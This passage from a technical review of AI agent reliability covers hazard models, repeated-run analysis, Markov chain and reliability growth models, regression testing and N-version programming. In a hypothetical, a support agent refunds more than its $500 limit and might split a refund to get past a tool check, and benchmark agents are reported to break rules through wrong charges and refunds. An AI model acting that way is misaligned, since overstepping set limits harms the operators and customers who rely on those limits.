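where s is a constant and k is the shape of the hazard within the task. If the distribution of Z can take any form, a log-logistic horizon curve with slope β is compatible with every k from β upwards. Similarly, a Weibull fit with a shape of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6, so the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. More data of the same kind would make the curve more precise but would not narrow this range. Only a log-logistic slope above 1 would settle the direction, since k would then have to be above 1 as well.

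Step-by-step data can still mix runs with different chances of failure. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave agents 20 chances to take a small reward instead of waiting for a larger one, and counted taking it as a failure. In 84,540 runs, 6.2% failed at the first step and about one in six failed overall, so the average hazard after the first step was below 0.7% per step. But these figures pool eight models, mostly small or old, and 64 combinations of conditions, including instructions to act as a child or to crave the reward. The hazard may have fallen only because the runs most likely to fail did so at the first step.

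### What repeated runs add

Runs of the same task share its difficulty, so their agreement carries information that a single run lacks. In Ruiqi Zhao's model, the probability that two runs of a task both succeed is

e^(−2Z · (t/s)^k)

Doubling the exponent has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times longer. This holds for every value of Z, so the chance of two successes at length t, averaged over tasks, is S(2^(1/k) · t). If the hazard is constant (k = 1), an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task. If k is 2, the matching length is 1.4 hours, and if k is 0.7, it is 2.7 hours. An assessor can plot the chances of one success and of two successes against task length and read k from the horizontal distance between the curves.

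If the hazard were constant, pass^4 horizons would also be four times shorter than ordinary ones. In METR's data they were only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which in this model corresponds to a k of about 1.6, meaning the hazard rises during the task.

Ruiqi Zhao applied the method to an older and a newer METR data release. The 95% interval for k was not entirely below 1 in any of the main analyses, so there was no evidence of a falling hazard. Among models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the interval was entirely above 1 for all five in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one. GPT-5.2 had the longest horizon of these models, about 17 hours, and its estimated k was 2.2, with an interval from 1.01 to 5.0.

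These results depend heavily on the choice of data. Shared server problems can give runs launched together the same outcome, which raises the estimate of k. When Ruiqi Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the interval for k stayed above 1 for all five models in the older release, but for only three of the five models that could be tested in the newer one. When the data included only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten models in the newer release had an interval above 1. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which these data cannot confirm.

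### Whether long tasks start out as hard as short ones

An assessor who reads k as a change in the chance of failure during a task has to assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Ruiqi Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It could easily be false for agents, since a long task may have a longer brief or a larger codebase.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step of a 24-step task and a 2% chance at each step of a 48-step task, because the longer task has longer instructions. The hazard is constant within each run, and the agent completes 79% of the short tasks and 38% of the long ones. Someone who reads these figures as one survival curve will wrongly conclude that the hazard rises from 1% to 3% per step after step 24.

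Final outcomes almost never reveal when it is wrong to assume that short and long tasks share a single survival curve, because one can always be drawn through success rates that fall as tasks get longer. Repeated runs and better estimators don't help, except in special cases. To test the assumption, an assessor needs to know whether each run was still correct at a fixed checkpoint, in short and long tasks that begin the same way.

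Ruiqi Zhao ran four experiments of this kind. Each had a written plan that fixed the main analysis in advance, although no outside registry held the plans. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and had to compute a chain of values, each from the one before:

x_k = a_k · x_(k−1) + b_k

The short task was identical to the first half of the long one. Each experiment used 100 new chains and ran each chain eight times at each length. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 values right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to 48 values. The table shows the loss of accuracy on the shared steps in all four experiments.

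| Experiment | Model | Task lengths | Loss on the shared steps, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| 2 | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| 2 | Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| 3 | Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| 4 | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

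The prefix assumption, that the failure rate at a given step does not depend on how many steps follow, did not hold in any test. In the second experiment, with the recommended settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

To find the cause, the third experiment gave the models long lists but asked for only the first 24 values. For Qwen3-8B, longer lists accounted for most of the loss, even though they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, and asking for more values had little effect. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half of the loss, and asking for more values accounted for much of the rest.

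The hazard also rose within runs. If it had been constant, a chain's chance of being right through step 48 would have been the square of its chance of being right through step 24. In the first experiment, average success at step 48 was 49.5 percentage points lower than this predicts. Both effects were therefore present, and estimates of the rise from final outcomes alone were too high. In the second experiment, with the recommended settings, one estimator gave a k of 7.45 from final outcomes at different lengths but 4.20 from the steps within runs.

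When Ruiqi Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short task. An operator might get a similar benefit by splitting long jobs into parts, but only if something checks the intermediate result before the next part begins.

The experiments used arithmetic exercises and two fairly small open models, with no tools and no changing environment. They show that the prefix assumption can fail and how to test it, but they don't measure the size of the effect in agents' work. Until somebody records checkpoints in realistic tasks of different lengths, METR's data can't establish whether an agent's hazard rises, falls or stays constant as it works. An operator who wants to make a claim about ten-hour tasks therefore has to test the agent on tasks of that length.

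### Markov chain models

Another approach lets the hazard depend on what the agent is doing instead of how long it has been running. R. C. Cheung introduced such a model for ordinary software in 1980. It treats the parts of a program as states, each with its own reliability, and the way people use the program determines how often control passes from one part to another.

The mathematical tool is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. For an agent, the working states might be planning, calling a tool and retrying. Two further states, success and failure, end the run. Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities between working states, and let r list each state's probability of moving directly to success. With I as the identity matrix, the probability of eventual success from each state is

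(I − Q)^(−1) · r

and the probability of success within d steps is

(I − Q^d) · (I − Q)^(−1) · r

The entries of (I − Q)^(−1) are the expected numbers of visits to each state before the run ends.

Suppose an agent alternates between planning and calling tools. After planning, it calls a tool 80% of the time, finishes correctly 18% of the time and fails 2% of the time. A tool call leads back to planning 95% of the time and to failure 5% of the time. An agent that starts by planning has a 0.18 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.95), or 75%, chance of eventually succeeding. If a backup tool halved the failures during tool calls, that chance would rise to 82%. Developers can use such a model to estimate which repair would help most before rerunning a benchmark.

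Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, present TraceToChain, a program that builds these models from records of agent runs. It works as follows:

1. It describes each step by features such as the type of tool, any error code and whether the step was a retry.
2. It groups similar steps into clusters, which become the states.
3. It counts the transitions. With m working states, it estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as (c_ij + 1) / (c_i + m + 2), where c_ij is the number of such moves and c_i is the number of all moves out of i. The added 1 prevents a move that never occurred in the records from getting a probability of zero.
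4. It tests the fit in two ways. One test compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success. The other checks whether a chain that also remembers the previous state would describe the records better.
5. It calculates uncertainty intervals for the transition probabilities.

If the chain fails either test, the developer should not use it for reliability estimates. Both tests are necessary. Tran-Truong and Le generated 15 sets of records from a process with a longer memory. On all 15, the chain passed the test of steps to success but failed the memory test.

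They then tried the whole procedure on records modelled on seven agent frameworks. For each framework, they fitted a chain to 200 runs and compared its predictions with the results of 200 other runs. The predicted and observed shares of runs that had succeeded by a given step never differed by more than 5.3 percentage points. With 200 test runs, chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

However, the records were synthetic and generated by a Markov chain, so the test shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but not that agents behave like one. Tran-Truong and Le did not validate it on raw runs from SWE-bench or τ-bench, and they postpone doing so until suitable step-level data exist. An error of up to five points would also be too large to support a claimed failure rate of 1%.

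A chain will probably fit real agents poorly. A false assumption at step 3 can cause a failure at step 40, and the label "calling a tool" doesn't show whether the agent has made that assumption. In Ruiqi Zhao's experiments, the same step was harder in a longer task, so a chain fitted to short tasks would have overestimated success on long ones. A single chain also treats all tasks as equally difficult, which implies that pass^k equals the overall success rate raised to the power k. In METR's repeated runs, outcomes agree far more often than this implies. Tran-Truong and Le recommend using the gap between pass^k and the overall success rate raised to the power k as a warning sign.

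They also show that a very simple chain leads to the formula of the Goel-Okumoto model, a reliability growth model from 1979. The chain has one working state, a small chance of success at each step and a much smaller chance of failure. The share of runs that have succeeded by step d is then approximately

1 − e^(−bd)

where b is the chance of success per step. In the Goel-Okumoto model, a curve of the same form gives the share of a program's faults that testers have found by a given time. In the chain, it describes how quickly runs finish. Nobody removes a fault, and the agent at the end of the curve is the same as at the start, so a good match is no evidence that the agent is becoming more reliable.

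## Whether reliability growth models fit agents that are fixed and updated

A test result describes one configuration, but developers rarely keep an agent unchanged for long. They review its failures, fix what they can and release it again. To use a reliability growth model, an engineer fits a curve to the failures recorded while a team finds and repairs faults, then extends the curve to predict how often the repaired program will fail. If this worked for agents, an operator could forecast next month's failure rate from the existing log, without new tests.

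### Four growth models

The Jelinski-Moranda model of 1972 assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each is equally likely to cause the next failure, and that engineers remove the responsible fault at once without adding another. After i − 1 repairs, the failure rate is

φ · (N − i + 1)

where φ is the rate that each fault contributes. Every repair therefore lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, lists further assumptions, including that failures are independent and that the program runs in testing as it will in production.

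The Goel-Okumoto model of 1979 treats failures as random events whose expected rate falls over time. The expected number of failures by time t is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

where a is the number of faults that testers would eventually find and b is the rate at which each one surfaces. (The curve has the same form as the one that *Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives for an agent's finished runs.) The failure rate at time t is abe^(−bt), which approaches zero as the supply of faults runs out.

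In the Musa-Okumoto model of 1984, later repairs help less than earlier ones. The expected number of failures is

μ(t) = (1/θ) · ln(1 + λ₀θt)

where λ₀ is the initial failure rate and θ sets how quickly the rate falls. The total has no upper limit, so the program never runs out of faults. Littlewood built a model on the same idea, which *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (2026) explains as large faults surfacing quickly and subtle ones taking a long time.

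An earlier model, which Littlewood and Verrall published in 1973, allows a repair to make the program worse. The failure rate after each repair is a random draw from a gamma distribution with shape α and a second parameter, ψ(i), that grows with the number of repairs. The expected time to the next failure is

ψ(i) / (α − 1)

Suppose α is 2 and a repair raises ψ from 100 tasks to 110. The expected number of tasks until the next failure also rises from 100 to 110, but there is still a 46% chance that the failure rate went up.

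### A forecast, and what a new model does to it

Suppose an operator fits the Goel-Okumoto model to an agent's log and gets a = 100 faults and b = 0.02 per thousand tasks. The model then predicts 100 × (1 − e^(−2)), or about 86, failures in the first 100,000 tasks, with the failure rate falling from 2 to 0.27 per thousand tasks over that period.

A Musa-Okumoto curve with the same initial rate and the same number of failures after 100,000 tasks gives a very different forecast.

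| | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the first 50,000 tasks | 63 | 58 |
| Failures in the first 100,000 tasks | 86 | 86 |
| Failure rate at 100,000, per thousand tasks | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Failures in the next 100,000 tasks | 12 | 33 |
| Total tasks until the rate reaches 0.1 per thousand | 150,000 | 550,000 |

The operator could hardly tell from the log which curve is right, because the curves differ by only about five failures at the halfway point, and such a count typically varies by about eight by chance alone.

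Suppose the operator replaces the language model after 100,000 tasks, when 13 or 14 faults remain under the Goel-Okumoto curve. If the new model keeps these faults and adds 50 that each surface as often, the failure rate jumps from 0.27 to 1.27 per thousand tasks, and the next 100,000 tasks produce about 55 failures instead of the 12 expected without the change. If the new model has none of the old faults and only five of its own, the rate drops to 0.1 per thousand, and the next 100,000 tasks produce about four failures. The old log has no information about which case will occur. Running the new model for 10,000 tasks would give the operator a good idea without using the old curve, since the first case would produce 11 or 12 failures and the second about one.

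### The record on ordinary software

Yim counts more than a hundred growth models. Critics have long objected that researchers fitted many of them to the same few small datasets, so a model's good fit to one of those datasets is little evidence that it will fit the next program.

The Goel-Okumoto model assumes that all faults are equally likely to cause a failure. Adams's study of IBM products is evidence against this, because about a third of the faults would almost never cause one. When faults are this unequal, the first repairs remove the ones that cause failures most often, and the failure rate falls steeply. Under the model's assumption, a steep fall means that the faults are running out, so the fitted curve continues the fall and tends to forecast too low a failure rate.

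A growth curve can predict an improvement that has not begun. *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) fitted a logistic growth curve to 14 days of failures from an IBM program. The curve steepens throughout those 14 days, meaning that failures arrive at an increasing rate. When extended to 21 days, it begins to level off at about day 14.6, just after the data end. The forecast of better reliability therefore comes from the logistic formula, which has to level off at some point.

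Huynh also used simulated failure histories to test a statistical procedure for counting how many times the underlying trend changes direction in this way. In one group of 200 histories, the procedure gave a single number for only 22, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

### Repairing code and repairing behaviour

An agent is partly ordinary code, and repairs to that code can meet the assumptions of a growth model. Suppose a support agent sometimes refunds more than its $500 limit. A developer can add a check to the refund tool that rejects larger amounts. The check works the same way every time, so if all refunds go through the tool, no single refund can exceed the limit again. The agent might then split a large refund into two payments. The developer would have to test for this, but ordinary bug fixes have side effects too.

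The developer could instead add a sentence about the limit to the prompt. This might reduce excessive refunds from 2% of the relevant requests to 0.1%, but a growth model would count the fault as fully removed. The language model also reads the prompt at every step of every task, so the new sentence could make the agent less likely to issue a legitimate $40 refund. Retraining or replacing the language model can change the agent's behaviour on any task.

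Repairing the code around the model can make an agent much more reliable. According to *FIRE* (2026), agents that work in a computer terminal often fail because the system loses a finished solution during delivery. Adding a small layer of runtime rules based on observed failures made success more repeatable without retraining. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested simple checks, one of which recomputes an agent's stated total from the tool results it received. The checks caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 opportunities. Their developer wrote them after studying failures from the same runs, which biases the result upward, but they did about as well at a higher temperature, catching 65% of failures with no false alarms in 38 opportunities.

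Repairs to behaviour are harder to confirm, because an agent may pass the second time without any repair. *AgentTether* (2026) compares several repair methods on 123 failed runs. The paper's own method turned 69% of them into successes, but rerunning the agent without any repair did so for 43%. Reflexion, in which the agent criticises its own failed attempt, reached 45%. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a repair that sends arithmetic to a calculator should have fixed the most common error, but it did not do detectably better than a retry.

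An unchanged agent can also appear to gain and lose faults. In *FIRE*'s tests, 16 to 19 of 87 tasks, depending on the model, passed in exactly one of two identical attempts. A developer who changed nothing between attempts would therefore see, on average, eight or nine tasks that looked repaired and as many that looked broken. A growth model fitted to a log of these apparent repairs would be fitting noise.

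*Repairs for Whom?* (2026) recommends verifying each repair on the deployed agent, because a fix that works with a stronger model may fail with the one in use. The developer also needs to rerun the unrepaired agent as a control, the same number of times as the repaired one.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) is more optimistic about cataloguing failures. It argues that once a deployment has fixed boundaries, its failure modes are finite, a few of them cause most of the failures, and developers can target these with tools, validators and better retrieval. This is plausible for a narrow product such as a billing agent, and it would justify assuming something like the fixed number of faults in the Goel-Okumoto model. But a finite list can still be very long, as it was for the IBM products, and the developer would have to recheck the whole list after changing the language model.

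### Regressions

A regression is a task that worked before a change but fails, or fails more often, after it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) counts regressions after changing the scaffold rather than the prompt or model. Six models attempted 17 engineering simulation tasks five times each, first in a single pass and then inside each of two scaffolds that let them run and revise their code.

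| Scaffold | Newly solved | More reliable | Less reliable | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleAgent | 10 | 31 | 11 | 1 |
| OpenHands | 9 | 22 | 13 | 5 |

Each row covers 102 combinations of model and task. Both scaffolds helped overall, but between 12% and 18% of combinations got worse. Some of the declines and some of the gains are surely due to chance. If an agent has a steady 60% chance of success on a task and attempts it five times before a change and five times after, the second score will be lower 37% of the time, and higher equally often, even if the change did nothing.

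Reliably detecting a regression takes many more runs. A developer needs about 435 independent tests of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that an update lowered an agent's success rate from 95% to 90%. A team that ships a new prompt every week and checks it on 50 tasks will miss most declines of this size, and could miss several in a row while believing that its fixes are accumulating.

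### When a change invalidates old evidence

Pan and colleagues' rule is that developers retest whatever a change affects, so how much of the old evidence remains valid depends on which tasks the change can affect.

| Change | Old results that may still hold |
|---|---|
| Stricter permission check in one tool | Tasks that never trigger the check |
| New wrapper for one tool | Tasks that don't use the tool, if its description in the prompt is the same |
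| New documents for retrieval | Tasks whose searches return the same text as before |
| Edited prompt | None without retesting, since every step reads the prompt |
| Retrained or replaced model | None directly |

Even in the last row's case, the old results can still be useful. An assessor might use them to justify a prior belief about the new version in a conservative Bayesian calculation, but would have to defend the claim that the two versions are alike. The developer can also rerun the old test cases on the new version.

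Changes in use can make a growth model's results misleading even when the agent stays the same. In the billing agent example, the failure rate nearly doubled because the share of disputes grew, but a growth model fitted to that log would treat the rise as the result of bad repairs. If the log records failures per week but not the number of tasks, there is also no way to tell whether failures rose because the agent handled more tasks or because a new version was worse.

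### Self-driving cars and other machine learning systems

The best public data for testing growth models on AI come from self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report the miles they test and every disengagement, when a car leaves autonomous mode. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), Hong, Min and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements of four companies' cars between December 2017 and November 2019. They modelled each car's expected disengagement rate as a growth curve multiplied by the distance it drove, and compared three standard curves with a flexible one that can take almost any rising shape.

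Among the standard curves, Gompertz fit best for Waymo and Cruise, Weibull for Pony AI and Musa-Okumoto for Zoox. For Waymo the choice was nearly arbitrary, because Gompertz scored 2,769.70 and Musa-Okumoto 2,769.78 on AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Of the two, only Gompertz eventually levels off, so two years of data from 123 cars were not enough to tell what to expect in the long run. The flexible curve fit better than any standard one for every company except Zoox, but it has no fixed formula and so gives little basis for a forecast.

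Hong and colleagues concluded that reliability improved at Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI. Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a simpler model, in which each company's rate per mile changes by a constant percentage every month. The intervals in the table follow from their estimates.

| Company | Disengagements | Thousand miles | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
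| Cruise | 154 | 1,279 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 98 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent random events would. Pan and colleagues widened the interval to allow for this, and Waymo's improvement is then no longer distinguishable from no change. For Waymo, they recommend continued monitoring instead of reporting progress. Pony AI's steep fall also deserves caution, because all of its events in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little.

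The companies kept updating their software during these two years, as agent developers do, so the fits show that a growth curve can describe a changing AI system after the fact, but not that it would have predicted the effect of the next update. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of failure, since a safety driver may take over needlessly or miss a dangerous manoeuvre.

Growth models have also been applied to machine learning experiments. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which Faddi and colleagues trained an image classifier and attacked it with deliberately altered pictures. They counted the misclassified images, retrained the classifier on a mixture of clean and altered pictures, and repeated the cycle. They then fitted growth models that included the strength and type of attack, using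 90% of the data to predict the remaining 10%. Pan and colleagues report that these extra variables helped the models follow the failure counts. But the models include the total number of failures that unlimited testing would reveal, and it is hard to see what that total means when the attacker can always alter another picture. Accuracy also fell and recovered during the experiment, whereas a basic growth model allows only improvement.

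Failures can also trigger one another. In a self-driving car, a blurred camera image can cause the car to miss an object, which can then cause an error in locating it. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, split each component's error rate into one part that originates in the component and another triggered by upstream errors. Similarly, an agent might retrieve an outdated policy and then make three wrong tool calls as a result. If these were logged as four separate faults, a standard growth model would produce misleading estimates. Their data come from a simulator into which they injected errors, so the method can show how errors spread but not how often they start.

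Yim studied seven years of outages at a group of machine learning services with billions of users. He argues that growth models with a fixed number of faults do not suit software that changes daily or weekly, because developers keep adding faults while they remove others. His statistical support for this is limited, because he fitted 56 standard distributions to the outages and did not fit the growth models. None of the distributions passed a test of fit on daily totals at the usual 5% level, while at least ten passed on monthly totals.

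His forecasting results are more useful to an operator. The average of the previous six months predicted the next month's outages almost as well as a large pretrained forecasting model, whose average error was 1.3% smaller. Over the last two years, when outages were steadier, a moving average was the best method he tried. A moving average requires no assumption about how many faults remain. It can't anticipate the effect of an update either, but it incorporates that effect as new failures arrive.

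### The nearest record of a deployed agent

Nobody appears to have published a growth model fitted to the failure record of a deployed language model agent. Pan and colleagues write that the necessary field data are missing. None of their three case studies, which cover self-driving cars, an image classifier and simulated perception errors, includes a language model agent. Zheng and colleagues explain that public lists of AI incidents can't supply the missing data, because nobody knows how many systems are in use or how many incidents go unreported.

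The closest record is in *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), which studied Zara, an agent that conducts job interviews by video. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews in 14 batches, and the company released three new versions. The share of interviews with a critical failure peaked at 6.3% and then fell to 2.5%. An index of overall quality rose by 0.53 standard deviations.

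The improvement barely showed in the raw scores because a stricter reviewer joined partway through. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, which was more than the improvement itself. Zhang and Esposito could correct for this because the reviewers' work overlapped. Fitting a growth model to the uncorrected scores would have made it look as if the agent had stopped improving.

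Quality also changed between releases, when according to the company's records nothing had happened. A model vendor can alter a model without renaming it, and the people using an agent can change. Zhang and Esposito therefore treat reliability as something that drifts at random between measurements, and calculate how long a measurement remains useful. Let P be the variance of the estimate when it is new, q the variance that drift adds each week, and D the size of change that matters to the operator. The estimate loses its value after

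(D² − P) / q

weeks. For Zara, with D set to the largest change they observed at a release, this came to about five weeks. They warn that the figure is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden shifts. An operator of another agent would have to estimate q from its own repeated measurements.

Zara's record would still not be enough for a classical growth model, because it gives quality scores and failure rates for batches of interviews but does not list faults with their repair dates. A growth model might suit the failures in which sound and picture lost synchronisation, since engineers can often trace such problems to ordinary software. These made up 73% of critical failures.

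For agents in general, Pan and colleagues suggest recording each failure with the number of task-hours or tool calls and the versions of the model, tools and memory policy. An analyst could then estimate a separate failure rate for each version and a trend common to all of them. This would work only if versions stay in service long enough. If a new version arrives every month and the log contains only monthly totals, the analyst cannot separate the effect of each version from the trend.

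### Reliability across model releases

Rabanser and colleagues measured how reliability differs between successive models. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, and again with reworded instructions, injected tool faults and altered data formats.

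Their overall reliability score improved only slightly over the 24 months. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to nothing on GAIA. The parts of the score moved differently:

- Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so.
- Most models coped well with tool faults, but rewording the instructions still hurt many of them.
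- Stated confidence came closer to actual success rates. On GAIA, however, some of the newest models were worse at telling their successes from their failures.
- Recent models broke fewer rules, a result that Rabanser and colleagues report separately from the overall score. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

A classical reliability growth model tracks one program while engineers remove its faults, but these are 15 different models from three companies. A trend across them describes the industry and can't forecast the failure rate of any one agent after its next repair.

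The score can also stay flat while the failure rate falls steeply, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to separate reliability from accuracy. For a task on which an agent succeeds with probability s, they define outcome consistency as (2s − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36. A model that went from the first to the second would have cut its failure rate from 100% to 20% while its consistency fell by almost two thirds. OpenAI's estimated success rate for its research agents doubled between March and October 2026, which suggests that failure rates can fall quickly.

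In *New Paper*, which summarizes an earlier version with 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect progress to stay linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The published set includes models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, so an operator who switches to one of those has to measure its reliability from the beginning.

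## N-version programming and code written by AI agents

One way to make a program more reliable is to have several teams write it separately, run all the versions on every input and take the majority answer. A fault in one version then does no harm as long as the others outvote it. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed this in 1978 as N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. N versions cost roughly N times as much as one, so interest came mostly from people who build safety-critical systems, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Coding agents have made extra versions cheap, and in 2026 two research groups measured how much reliability those versions add.

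### What independent failures would give

Suppose three versions each fail on 1% of inputs, independently of one another. The majority answer is wrong if two versions fail or all three do. There are three ways to choose the two that fail, so if p is the failure rate of one version, the majority fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 1%, this is 0.0298%, or about 0.03%. With five versions it would be 0.001%.

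If versions failed independently, teams would also need fewer tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a single program fails on less than 0.03% of inputs takes about 10,000 tests without a failure. Showing that it fails on less than 1% takes 299. A team could therefore test three versions 299 times each and, if none failed, calculate that a majority vote among them would fail on less than about 0.03% of inputs.

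An assessor who knows nothing about how the versions' failures coincide can say only that the majority of three versions with p = 1% is wrong on at most 1.5% of inputs, which is a weaker claim than the 1% for a single version. The three versions produce 0.03 individual failures per input on average, and every majority failure requires at least two of them.

### Inputs that defeat many versions

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why versions tend to fail together even if their programmers never communicate. It considers all the programs that a population of programmers might write to one specification, and defines θ(x) as the share of those programs that fail on input x. (Earlier, for agents, θ(x) was the chance that one agent fails on x in a given run. Here each program is deterministic, and the chance comes from which program the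 team happens to get.) The versions are drawn independently from this population, but they tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder for every version.

When three versions vote, the failure rate is the average of 3θ² − 2θ³ over the inputs that arrive in use. The table applies this formula to four invented populations, in each of which a single version fails on 1% of inputs.

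| Population | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 1% of versions | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% of inputs each defeat 10% of versions | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 2% of inputs each defeat half the versions | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.25% of inputs each defeat 80% of versions | 0.8% | 1.12% |

In the third population, voting does not reduce the failure rate. Each version is as likely to be wrong as right on a hard input, and so is the majority, however many versions vote. In the fourth, most versions are wrong on the hard inputs, so voting raises the failure rate, which approaches 1.25% as versions are added.

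The chance that two versions fail on the same input is

p² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ across inputs. Failures are independent only if this variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. Good programs are no exception, because a population of programs can fail very rarely and still concentrate its failures on a few inputs. In one of their hypothetical populations, no input defeats more than 10% of the versions and the average version fails on 0.02% of inputs. Getting the majority's failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if failures were independent, but it takes 17 once difficulty varies.

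### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods, where each method has its own pattern of difficulty. If a version made by method A fails on input x with probability θ_A(x), and one made by method B with probability θ_B(x), the chance that both fail is

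p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Versions written by two different methods can fail together less often than independent versions would, because a covariance can be negative and a variance can't. Suppose a version written by method A fails half the time on 2% of inputs, a version written by method B fails half the time on a different 2%, and neither fails on any other input. Each version still fails on 1% of inputs, but the two never fail together. Zavala and Huhns (2008) describe the best case as one in which each version fails only where others succeed.

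However, the methods must share less than a fiftieth of their hard inputs for the two versions to fail together less often than independent versions would. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, both versions fail on 0.25% of inputs, which is 25 times the rate under independence. A new programming language or a different coding tool therefore helps only to the extent that it changes which inputs are hard.

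### The Knight-Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986, is the best-known test of independence. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. To decide, it checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and it outputs 241 true-or-false results.

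The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They drew a new set of 200 for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. An input counted as a failure if any of the 241 values was wrong.

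Individually the programs were good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. To test independence, Knight and Leveson took the observed failure rate p_i of each version and calculated the chance that no version fails on a given input,

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the chance P₁ that exactly one does. If failures are independent, two or more versions fail together with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. By The Shape of Code's calculation, that comes to about 127 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, roughly 100 standard deviations too many. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

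They found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Some of the unshared faults were slips, such as typing y[i] for y[j] in a function call, which made one program fail 1,297 times. The shared faults were mostly subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. Others had to check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but they checked for only one of the two angles that indicate a line. That fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

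Knight and Leveson did not attribute the coincident failures to the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were very similar, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. In a follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson traced most of the coincident failures to a few categories of fault.

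### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued for several years that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one.

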